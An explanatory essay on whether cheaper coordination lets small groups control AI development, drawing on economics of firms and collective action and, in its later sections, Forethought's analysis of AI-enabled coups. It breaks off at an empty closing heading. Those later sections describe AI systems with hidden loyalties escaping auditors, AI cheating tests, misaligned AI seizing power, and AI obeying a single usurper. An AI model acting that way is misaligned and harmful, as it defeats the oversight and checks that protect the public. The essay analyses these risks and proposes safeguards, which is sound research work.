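# Whether lower coordination costs let small groups keep control of AI development

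## The argument, and what coordination costs are

Coordination costs are the money, time and effort it takes people to find partners, talk to them, reach an agreement and make sure everyone keeps it. Computers and networks have lowered some of these costs, and AI may lower more of them. This matters for AI development because only a few companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable models. If coordination has become easy, a small group might be able to keep control of AI development, which means the power to decide how fast the most capable AI advances and who may build or use it.

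*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed with him in social media posts the same day. Four leaders of rival companies can therefore agree within a day. The question is whether they, or the leaders of any one of those companies, can also decide what happens to AI.

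### What it costs to act together

The idea that cooperation itself has costs goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist. Economists of the time taught that prices direct production with nobody in charge, yet a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager orders it. Coase argued that companies exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, in which the employee accepts a wage and agrees to obey the employer's directions within limits. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), gave a fuller list of these "transaction costs", including inspections and arrangements for settling disputes.

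Coase thought one giant firm does not produce everything because organising gets harder as a firm grows, and a stretched manager puts people and materials to poorer use. A firm therefore grows until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm. He expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, since they made it cheaper to direct work at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market. If the telephone lowered the cost of using the market more, firms would shrink. The theory alone is not enough to predict whether an invention will make firms larger or smaller.

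For people who want to act together on AI, coordination costs have five parts.

- **Finding partners.** A company that wants a slowdown has to know which rivals could train a model as good as its own.
- **Communicating.** Two developers exchange results from tests of dangerous capabilities.
- **Bargaining.** They settle how much computing power anyone may use in one training run, and who gives up most by accepting that figure.
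- **Monitoring.** Each checks that the other has not begun a bigger run in a data centre it never mentioned.
- **Enforcing.** Someone makes a breach expensive, for instance by cutting off the offender's supply of chips.

A network clearly makes it easier for parties to find each other and communicate. It helps only partly with bargaining, because drafts travel instantly but the parties still want different things. Its effect on monitoring is mixed. Inspectors can read a company's computer logs from another continent, but only if the company hands over accurate logs, and encryption also makes concealment easier. A network helps least with enforcement, because a company that learns within an hour that a rival has broken a promise still needs a court, a government or a believable threat of its own to make the rival comply.

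AI might lower the later costs on the list. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) to lower the costs of search, communication, contracting and contract enforcement. They also expect new friction, such as congestion when everyone's agents crowd into the same market. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes using AI as a trusted go-between. Parties could show it secrets they would never show each other, which would make bargaining and monitoring easier. The proposal depends on AI systems secure enough for rivals to trust.

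Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the boldest version of the argument in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Human workers can pass on only some of what they know, and most would rather not work. AI agents exchange information almost instantly, and a designer could in principle build them never to shirk, which would leave nothing to monitor or enforce. Hadfield and Koh also note that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising for. They cite evidence that machines can coordinate without an explicit bargain. In repeated pricing games, independent algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there are signs that the same thing happened in Germany's retail petrol market after 2017. Coordination on AI development is probably harder, because petrol stations display their prices publicly, while the size of a rival's next training run is not public.

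### Why small groups organise more easily

The classic account of group size is by another economist, Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) disputes the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. Olson studied collective goods, which are benefits that nobody in a group can keep from the others once someone has provided them. Each member wants the benefit but would like somebody else to provide it. Enjoying what a group achieves without contributing one's share is called free-riding.

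In Olson's account, a group member gains by paying for a shared good alone whenever *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the good's value to the whole group, *C* is its total cost, and *F* is the fraction of the value that goes to that member. If a good is worth 100 and costs 20, each member of a group of four equal members receives 25, so any one of them could pay the full 20 and still gain. In a group of 193 equal members, each receives only about 0.5, so no one will pay 20 for it. Inequality makes it more likely that someone will provide the good, because a member with a large enough stake may pay even if the rest pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Even small groups usually provide less of the good than would be best for them, because each payer ignores what the others gain.

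Many groups fall between these cases: no member would provide the good alone, yet each one's contribution is large enough that the others would notice if it stopped. If one member stops contributing, the others may stop too, and knowing this may keep everyone contributing, though Olson regarded the outcome as indeterminate. This deterrent depends on members noticing a free-rider, and Olson defined noticing by what members actually know. A group of four therefore gains no advantage here from its small size if its members can't see what the others are doing. Four AI companies with closed data centres may be in this position.

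Larger groups are also harder to organise, partly because more pairs of members might need to talk. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, since each member has *n* − 1 possible partners and multiplying the two counts every pair twice. That makes 6 pairs for four companies and 18,528 for the 193 member states of the United Nations.

The formula gives an upper limit, because a secretariat that deals with each state separately needs only 193 links. It also shows why lower costs need not favour small groups. Suppose that each link costs 10 units and that an agreement is worth 50,000 to whichever group makes it. Four companies would spend 60 units and go ahead, but the 193 states would have to spend 185,280, so they would do nothing. If technology cut the cost of a link to 1 unit, the companies would save 54 units on an agreement they would have made anyway, while the states' cost would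 fall to 18,528 and their agreement would become worth making. Olson explained why small groups have an advantage at any given level of costs, but he did not show that lower communication costs widen it. They could well narrow the part of the advantage that comes from being easier to organise. They would not change the other part, which is that each member of a small group receives a larger share of the gain.

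The number of people involved still matters when the coordination cost per link falls. In Farach's (2026) economic model of managers and their teams, AI lowers the cost of each link towards a floor that remains for consequential decisions. There is a limit to how many people one manager can direct unless that floor is zero.

Olson made another distinction, which suggests that the four company heads would find it harder to make an agreement work. Some groups, such as lobbies, welcome newcomers because another member takes nothing from the rest. But when firms cut output to hold up a price, a firm outside the deal can expand and take the sales they have given up. Collusion therefore generally needs every firm in the market, and each one can hold out for a better share. An agreement to slow AI resembles both cases. Everyone benefits from the lower risk of an accident, including outsiders, but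 customers who want the newest model will go to whoever still builds it. So the commercial side of the agreement depends on how many developers *could* compete, however few have signed. Olson allowed one exception: an agreement can survive a lone holdout whose own costs rise steeply as it expands. A developer that cannot get more chips would be in that position.

### Which small group, and how much control

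"Small group" can mean two things. One is the few leaders of a single organisation, such as a chief executive and a board. They have the authority Coase described to direct people who have agreed to obey within limits. But they face the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting people who act on your behalf to do what you want. Engineers can deliberately work slowly, leak information or resign. AI could ease this problem if it does the engineers' work. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises the concern that automation will reduce the value of human labour and so empower small groups with large AI workforces. It also considers the counterargument that power might stay distributed by default. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai thinks that AI workers aligned to one chief executive would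 remove almost all of a company's internal coordination costs.

The other kind of small group is a coalition of a few companies or states, none of which can give the others orders. The main danger to a coalition is defection, when one member breaks the agreement for its own gain while the rest keep it. A loyal AI workforce does nothing to prevent defection and might make it easier, since a company whose AI systems never leak can cheat more secretly.

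Control also comes in degrees. The lowest is control over one's own models, meaning what to train, when to release it and whom to serve. A company's executives largely have this already, subject to the law and to their staff. Control over the pace of the leading developers is harder, because they all have to speed up or slow down together. The highest is control over entry, the power to decide whether anyone else can build AI as good as the group's own. This requires constraining people who never joined any agreement, including foreign governments and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Four executives who announce a slowdown are claiming, at most, control over the leading developers' pace, and unless they also control entry, they will lose it when someone else catches up.

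### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the larger idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because violations are easy to detect and punish. All of these could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among those problems.

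Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He argued partly from history, in which people have moved from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, a trend towards larger-scale political organisation. He also argued that better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, would help a singleton to form, as would better communication and AI. Cryptography might hinder a singleton, at least one that relies on strong central control. He added that a singleton could form without worldwide agreement if one agency gained a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and used it to stop the others from catching up.

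The historical part of Bostrom's argument gives little support to the idea that a few people will rule. Political units can grow larger without fewer people being in charge, and a world republic with billions of voters would also continue his trend. The technological part is more relevant to small groups, but it depends mostly on surveillance and a technological lead, and much less on easier communication. Bostrom also did not treat a singleton as good in itself. If one state among many turns bad, others can overtake it or take in its emigrants, but under a bad singleton there would be no outside states to do this.

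### Four premises

The argument that cheaper coordination will let a small group keep control of AI development needs four premises:

1. Information technology has lowered coordination costs.
2. The fall in costs helps a small group more than it helps the larger groups that could stop it.
3. Lower coordination costs are enough to make the members keep their agreements.
4. A group that keeps its agreements can stop others from building equal AI.

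No premise on the list guarantees the next. If everyone has a telephone, including staff and voters, the first premise holds but the second fails. Partners who reach a deal quickly may still break it, so the third can fail. Even if they all keep to the deal, a competitor can overtake them, so the fourth can fail. For the leaders of a single organisation, the third premise means that the people and machines under them must carry out their orders. The fourth separates control over entry from the lower grades of control. It depends on chips, knowledge and the power to coerce, and less on communication than the other premises do.

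A global pause rests on the same premises. In a pause, all countries able to build advanced AI agree not to build it above some level of capability or computing power. Their governments have to agree on terms at a bearable coordination cost, keep to them, and stop anyone outside the agreement from building such AI. If only a few states could build it or supply the hardware, a pause would itself be the act of a small group, which would have to prevail over everyone who stood to lose by it. So anyone who believes that outsiders will always catch up with a cartel of AI companies has the same reason to doubt that a pause would last. If a pause is enforceable, the inspections and chip controls behind it could also help a few states shut out everyone else and carry on building. The incentives differ, though, because a coalition that shuts others out keeps its lead as a reward for holding together,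 whereas the parties to a pause have to forgo new advances themselves.

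## What information technology has done to the size and centralisation of organisations

Coordination costs are hard to measure directly, so economists have mostly looked at what happened to firms as computers spread. If information technology (IT) has lowered these costs, which is the first premise, firms should have changed in size, and decisions may have moved towards head office or away from it. Size and centralisation need separate evidence, because a company can grow while leaving more decisions to its branches.

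### Smaller firms, then larger ones

Coase's theory left open whether better communication would make firms grow or shrink. Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, predicted that firms would shrink. They compared Coase's two options, buying on a market and working under managers' direction, which they called a hierarchy. Markets have lower production costs, because many buyers share the same factories, but higher coordination costs. Cheaper coordination helps both but helps markets more, because they spend more on it.

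Suppose a company can make a part for 100 plus 10 in coordination costs, or buy it for 90 plus 30 in coordination costs, which cover finding and monitoring a supplier. The company makes the part itself, because that costs 110 in total and buying costs 120. If computers cut both coordination costs by three-quarters, buying becomes cheaper, at 97.5 compared with 102.5.

Their main example was air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservations, travel agents' share of bookings doubled from 35% to 70%. United's system at first sold only United flights, and American's listed all airlines' flights, with its own first. Owning the systems let the two companies favour their own flights until other airlines and the regulator forced them to stop, although both went on collecting fees.

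Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, tested the prediction that IT makes firms smaller, using data on American industries from 1976 to 1989. They compared each industry's stock of IT with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. In industries that invested more in IT, the average firm later became smaller, and the fall was steepest two to three years after the investment. This delay makes it less likely that the shrinking led to the investment, but industry averages can't rule out that some other change caused both.

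Later evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used census records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. Most were large, with average sales above $1 billion. Among firms with the same number of employees, a firm that spent 1% more on IT per worker had about 0.1% higher sales. To check whether IT was the cause, they predicted each firm's IT spending from the share of desk jobs in its industry, and the estimate rose to about 0.65%. The effect on employment was smaller, and it disappeared in comparisons over three years or more. They call this "scale without mass". A firm uses IT to copy the routines of its best branch to the others, so its sales grow faster than its workforce.

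Among 815 industries, those whose IT spending grew faster also became more concentrated, meaning that the biggest firms took a larger share of sales.

To explain the reversal, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues suggest that IT first lowered the cost of dealing with outsiders, which encouraged outsourcing. Later systems, such as company-wide databases and cloud computing, then lowered the cost of running a large firm even faster. This is plausible, but they infer both costs from what happened to firms rather than measuring them. An explanation that fits both shrinking and growing firms is also not much help in predicting what AI will do. The evidence does loosely support the first premise, since on either account coordination became cheaper and firms reorganised in response.

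### Asking the boss or looking it up

Some large firms have used computers to take decisions away from their branches. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes Mrs. Fields Cookies, where headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. This is a single case and doesn't establish a general rule.

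*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) examines many firms, and begins with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because they could not easily consult anyone at home. They lost that power when it became easy to ask their superiors, and now they mostly follow instructions. Nurses gained power when it became easy to look up answers, and can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor.

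Their model makes this exact. Workers meet some problems often and others rarely. Each worker learns to solve the commonest ones and passes the rest to a manager. Learning costs *a* for each further problem, and every question takes up an amount *h* of the manager's time. It pays to keep learning until

*a* = *h* × *f* × *m*,

where *f* is how often the next problem comes up and *m* is what the manager's time costs. If *h* falls, the two sides balance only at a more frequent problem, so workers learn less and ask more. Decisions move up. If *a* falls, it becomes worthwhile to learn rarer problems, and decisions move down.

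Reducing the time a manager spends on each question does not necessarily let them direct more people. In the model, one manager can look after 1/(*h* × *q*) workers, where *h* is the time each question takes and *q* is the share of problems that workers pass up. If *h* is 0.1 and workers pass up a fifth of their problems, one manager can look after 50 workers. If *h* halves and workers respond by passing up two-fifths, the number is still 50.

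To test the model, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms in summer 2006. The main sample had 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Bloom and colleagues combined these answers into a score for the manager's autonomy. The interviewers also asked whether workers controlled their own pace and tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. A commercial database supplied the list of software each firm used.

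Two of the tools studied make information easier to access. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems bring a company's orders, stocks and finances together in one database, and computer-aided design and manufacturing software helps workers solve production problems. Intranets, here meaning private data lines between a company's sites, make communication easier.

The results mostly matched the model. ERP was associated with 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers, and intranets with 0.19 standard deviations less. A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ. Design and manufacturing software raised the chance that workers controlled both their tasks and their pace of work by about 10 percentage points; only 8% of firms gave workers that control. The software was also associated with about 28% more people reporting to each manager, though only about 3% of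 firms had it. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' autonomy as well, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

These effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculated what would happen if the use of each tool rose by 60%, roughly the gap in IT between Europe and the United States. More ERP would raise managers' autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations, and more intranets would lower it by 0.040. They consider this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% change in the share of employees with degrees. But adopting both tools would leave managers' autonomy almost unchanged.

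Two patterns suggest that the technology caused the differences. Firms closer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company SAP has its headquarters, were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. Industries that relied on intranets left more decisions to plant managers in countries where data lines were expensive. However, the estimates based on these patterns are about ten times the simple estimate for ERP and fifteen times the one for intranets, and the ERP test had only 165 observations, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

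Bloom and colleagues also considered whether an intranet frees plants from headquarters by letting them deal directly with each other, which matters for the second premise. They found that headquarters gained control instead. The effects were also no stronger in firms that spanned several countries or industries, where plants presumably have more to coordinate. Easier communication within a firm therefore benefited the people at the top more, at least over the decisions in the survey. But headquarters already had authority over plant managers, whereas OpenAI has none over Google DeepMind.

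Multinationals and firms with larger plants delegated more to their plant managers, so the growth of the biggest firms is poor evidence that a few people at the top now decide everything. AI could decentralise decisions by answering a junior engineer's question on the spot, or centralise them by summarising every engineer's work for the chief executive.

### AI and Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbourhood wants this week, and no planner could collect all such facts in time to use them, though AI might be able to.

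In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) model a wholesaler and a retailer whose joint revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts. Each one's effort *L* costs *L*²/2. While the retailer alone understands local demand, the two split the revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue it adds, so both work less than would maximise their total surplus, and each ends up with a surplus of 3/32. Once the wholesaler's AI can predict demand just as well, the retailer loses its bargaining power, and the wholesaler can hire it for the bare cost of its work. Total surplus rises from 3/16 to 1/4, but the wholesaler takes all of it and the retailer's share falls to zero.

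Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a fuller model with two local managers and a headquarters, as in a franchise with two cafés. A manager can put effort into learning local tastes, and headquarters can put effort into the business as a whole. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so each party works harder if it expects a larger share of the proceeds. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each one the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. Owning a café strengthens a manager's bargaining position, because an owner can still trade if talks with headquarters fail.

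Two quantities decide who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the fraction of a manager's productivity that remains without headquarters. Three parties can arrive in six orders. In one of them, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In three, the manager arrives before headquarters and can count only on trading alone. In the remaining two the manager arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. If a manager's extra effort is worth 1 when working with headquarters on one café, the part of the incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 when headquarters owns both cafés and 1/6 + α/2 when the managers own them. Central ownership is better whenever

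λ > 1 + 3α.

If a café operating alone keeps a fifth of its productivity, headquarters should own it when joint direction raises productivity by more than 60%. Central ownership can be better even below 60%, because it also encourages headquarters to work harder.

Suppose, as Hayek did, that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the café, while a manager who doesn't own it has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. Local ownership is then always better. AI can change this by turning know-how into data, for example by learning from sales records or transcripts of skilled employees at work. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition above applies again.

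The centre also has limited attention. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow two cafés needs joint direction to multiply productivity by more than six, while one that can follow all ten needs a gain of only about 25%. AI raises *K* because it can read far more than a human manager and look up whatever it has not read.

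The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, everyone agrees at the start on whichever ownership produces the most in total, so control goes wherever it is most efficient. Rival AI companies have made no such agreement, and a company would be unlikely to hand over its data centres because a competitor could run them better. Managers in the model also can't make deals without headquarters, so the model can't show what happens if AI makes it easier for branches to organise among themselves, which is what the second premise concerns. The model also assumes that headquarters receives the local knowledge intact, but a real manager who expected to lose the café might withhold some of that knowledge.

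Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge further limits to their own argument. AI could also give branches knowledge that only headquarters used to have. Machines may handle rare cases badly, distance delays signals, and laws may require a human decision. Local decisions can also work better in times of turbulence and innovation, and AI research fits that description. They expect most of these exceptions to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

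The historical evidence offered for that forecast is mainly about concentration. The four largest American retailers took less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and take over 40% today, and the ten largest American companies make up about 38% of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. Neither figure measures how centralised decision-making is inside those companies.

### A company staffed by copies

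Hadfield and Koh give another reason to expect larger firms. AI agents produce training data as they work, and a company can copy each improvement to all its agents at once, so firms with more agents may improve faster. What the agents learn in one industry may also be useful in another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which it becomes steadily cheaper for one firm to keep many different abilities, but at some point the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate almost everywhere. If that is right, today's trends in firm size would give little warning of the switch.

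They also point to new difficulties. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out as human errors often do. Agents might also cheat in ways that people cannot detect, and a company might need other agents to watch them, which would bring back monitoring costs in a different form.

Wei Dai goes further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a 2019 post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Dai thinks the coordination costs that limit a company's growth come mostly from people wanting different things. Copies of an AI loyal to one person would share the same goals, so that limit would largely disappear. Monopolies in different industries could then merge and supply each other at cost. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI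 should not run the whole economy, and thinks some governments might try this to outcompete the rest.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that loyal AI workers would still have different information and need to explain things to each other. Shah had worked in large companies and shared their aims, but found their plans too big and complex to understand easily. Dai considered this a much smaller problem than conflicting aims, because copies with the same goals can expect honest answers from each other, whereas a buyer has a reason to lie to a seller about what a product is worth to them. A giant company could also run its divisions almost as separate firms and coordinate them only where that was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people whose values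 match perfectly can coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out what Hanson thought the other obstacles were.

The study by Bloom and colleagues gives Shah's original objection more support than Shah did. Nobody in their model is disloyal. Managers and workers divide up decisions only because learning and asking take time, and this alone limits how many people one manager can direct. The results barely changed when Bloom and colleagues accounted for managers' bonuses. So an organisation has real costs even when its workers are perfectly loyal. AI may shrink those costs enormously, but as Farach's model showed, any cost that remains sets a limit.

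Dai and Shah also disagreed about politics. Shah expected competition law to keep companies from growing too powerful, and worried more about a government using AI to escape its voters' control. Dai replied that countries which resisted centralisation would fall behind those that embraced it. Shah doubted this, since a country can survive with a less efficient economy, but agreed that military competition would create pressure to centralise. Dai admitted there was reason to be wary of such predictions, since many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

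## Whether AI would free a small group from needing other people's help

Wei Dai's loyal AI workers would make a company cheaper to run and leave its leader with fewer people to persuade. The second premise, that easier coordination favours small groups, is strongest in this case. Telephones and email help both rulers and their opponents organise people, but if machines do the work, a ruler has hardly anyone to organise.

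### Why rulers have needed supporters

A ruler needs other people to collect taxes and guard the palace. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors use "winning coalition" for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in office, and *W* for the smallest number of supporters that is enough. These supporters come from the selectorate, a larger group of *S* people who have some say in choosing the leader. *W* may be millions of voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

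A ruler with 100 million to hand out can give 100,000 to each member of a coalition of 1,000. A million supporters would get only 100 each, so the ruler does better spending the money on roads and schools that they all use. A small coalition is also loyal if the selectorate, the pool from which its members are drawn, is large. A supporter who helps bring down the ruler has roughly a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. If *W* is 1,000 and *S* is a million, the chance is one in a thousand, and few will risk it.

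AI could shrink *W*, because a ruler does not need to reward a machine that cannot change sides. But by the same formula, half-automated rule could be fragile. Suppose ten technicians keep the machines running, and only twelve people in the country know how. A technician who deserts has a 10 in 12 chance of working for the next ruler. Until AI replaces the technicians too, the ruler depends on fewer people but has a weaker hold over each of them.

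Coups have failed because soldiers or officials refused to help. In March 1920 troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, who declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not release money, and workers went on strike. He gave up within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

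Even so, a coup can succeed with few willing helpers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each tries to be on the side that will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers believe it and go along with the coup, which makes the announcement true. A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the old government by coordinating first, because soldiers in the majority cannot safely find out how many others agree with them.

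Governing afterwards takes more help. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, since a regime could replace the people who refused.

### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the full argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It has four main steps:

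1. AI will outperform the best human experts at the work that matters for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and controlling robots.
2. Armies, governments and AI companies will use such AI in place of people.
3. A few leaders will decide whom these systems obey, or will have much better systems than anyone else.
4. Those leaders could then seize power, and keep it, without willing supporters.

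The first step requires AI far more capable than that of 2025, when they wrote. They estimate that an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Because the copies never sleep, each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The argument also depends on machines being able to do physical labour, including robots that can fully replace soldiers.

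Their argument for the second step relies mostly on competition. An army will automate quickly if it fears a rival, and in a crisis it may not wait for careful testing. A coup would not require the whole army to be automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

One of the three risk factors in the third step is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, just as current military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to its human operators. Davidson told AXRP that existing American law might allow this, although he thinks it would violate the intention of the Constitution, which limits a president's control of the army.

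Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but serves someone else. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI was weaker than the company's, or if the company showed them too little. In 2025 it would have been very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, and Forethought acknowledges that detection methods will improve too.

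The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI progress speeds up, a few months could become an enormous lead. A chief executive could also demand a version without the usual restrictions. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, is a mild example of exclusive access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems. Delaying public release protected people, but it also meant that one company decided who would be protected first. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards.

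A company executive has access to the best models by default but would have to hide any disloyalty to the state, perhaps for years, while outsiders invented new tests for it. A head of state, by contrast, can demand loyalty in public but must first get control of the technology. When Filan asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over, Davidson knew of no case and gave two reasons. Soldiers operate the weapons, and several companies supply them, so the companies would have to conspire. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed all the weapons would not need to conspire with others.

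Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a leader would have to attempt something outrageous and then succeed, and he gave each step perhaps a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives 16%. None of these figures is based on data, so they show little more than how seriously Davidson takes the risk.

### Trusting the machines

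A plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. Filan pointed out that an executive who created a secretly loyal system would have proof that AI can hide its aims, and would therefore have reason to wonder what it was hiding from them. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of an AI taking over the world.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have tests that its AI could not cheat, and it would probably release a model with some risk of misalignment anyway, so a plot would add little to the danger. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread the system more widely than planned. Davidson agreed, since a coup might fail if a competitor's AI controlled half the army. He thought this would make a worried company hesitate. He also doubted that one model would ever control an entire army directly, because armies use hundreds of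 different systems and secretly putting them all under one person's control might be impossible.

The objection applies only to leaders who are worried about misalignment. Someone who wrongly believes an AI is loyal will go ahead with a coup, which may still succeed. Forethought accepts that misaligned systems might then seize power for themselves. A usurper would struggle to prevent this, because most people would oppose the coup and could not be trusted to supervise the AI systems. Imperfect alignment therefore does more to stop a small group from keeping control than to stop it from trying to take it.

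### Rivals and refusals

Several developers of similar strength could check one another. Davidson thinks two would be enough to remove much of the risk. Each could examine the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could have one company's AI operate a robot and give the other's the ability to shut it down. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall because training costs are rising, the first company to automate its research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the projects for security.

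Competition is also a better check on company executives than on heads of state. If the law lets a head of state decide whom military AI obeys, having three suppliers does not help, because all three will build what the government specifies. Davidson thinks companies competing for government contracts would have little bargaining power.

Developers could instead train their models to refuse. A robot could refuse to fire on protesters, much as the KGB's special forces refused orders in 1991. But a refusal stops a coup only if the plotters need whoever refuses. Davidson estimated that a plotter could win with 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% were trained to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Singh's plotters hope the rest of the army will stand aside, so AI systems trained to do nothing could help a coup succeed, even though inaction can seem safe.

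Training models to follow the law raises the question of who interprets it. Filan gave the example of the United States Air Force, which the Constitution does not mention, although it provides for an army and a navy. Davidson suggested that AI could predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Filan also worried that models might obey the law too strictly, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding in advance which side it would take in such a conflict. Nobody has to do that today, because soldiers choose for themselves at the time.

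No balance between obedience and independent judgment makes a model safe in every case. A model that obeys its owner can help a usurper. If a model instead relies only on its own sense of right and wrong, it may not let anyone overrule it, which would leave people stuck with any mistakes in its values.

### Putting the supporters back

Many of Forethought's proposed safeguards would deliberately rebuild the winning coalition. It proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several officers, and a court might be able to veto those orders. Or each junior officer could command a few machines, so that a general would still have to persuade the officers. Forethought suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that each should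 have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

Inside AI companies, models should refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. Different teams should handle different stages of development, and independent auditors should inspect the models and their training data. These protections have to work against senior executives as well as outsiders.

Forethought would vary access to AI by capability. It would give the public AI that is good at strategy and general office work, because such AI is dangerous mainly when only one person has it. People who protect important computer systems would get hacking tools before others do. Weapons research would stay restricted, and several government bodies would supervise it.

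The obvious weakness is that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot change the terms of a contract alone, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so modest obstacles could prevent most attempts. Such obstacles are less likely to stop someone determined, like the Venezuelan head of state in Davidson's own example, who went to jail, came back, won an election and then dismantled the checks on his power.

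A president who fears that an AI company might seize power could also make things worse by putting loyal allies in charge of it. Safeguards that need agreement from rival parties are harder to misuse in this way, but they also take more effort to negotiate, so society would be accepting higher coordination costs to keep power divided.

### Losing bargaining power without a coup

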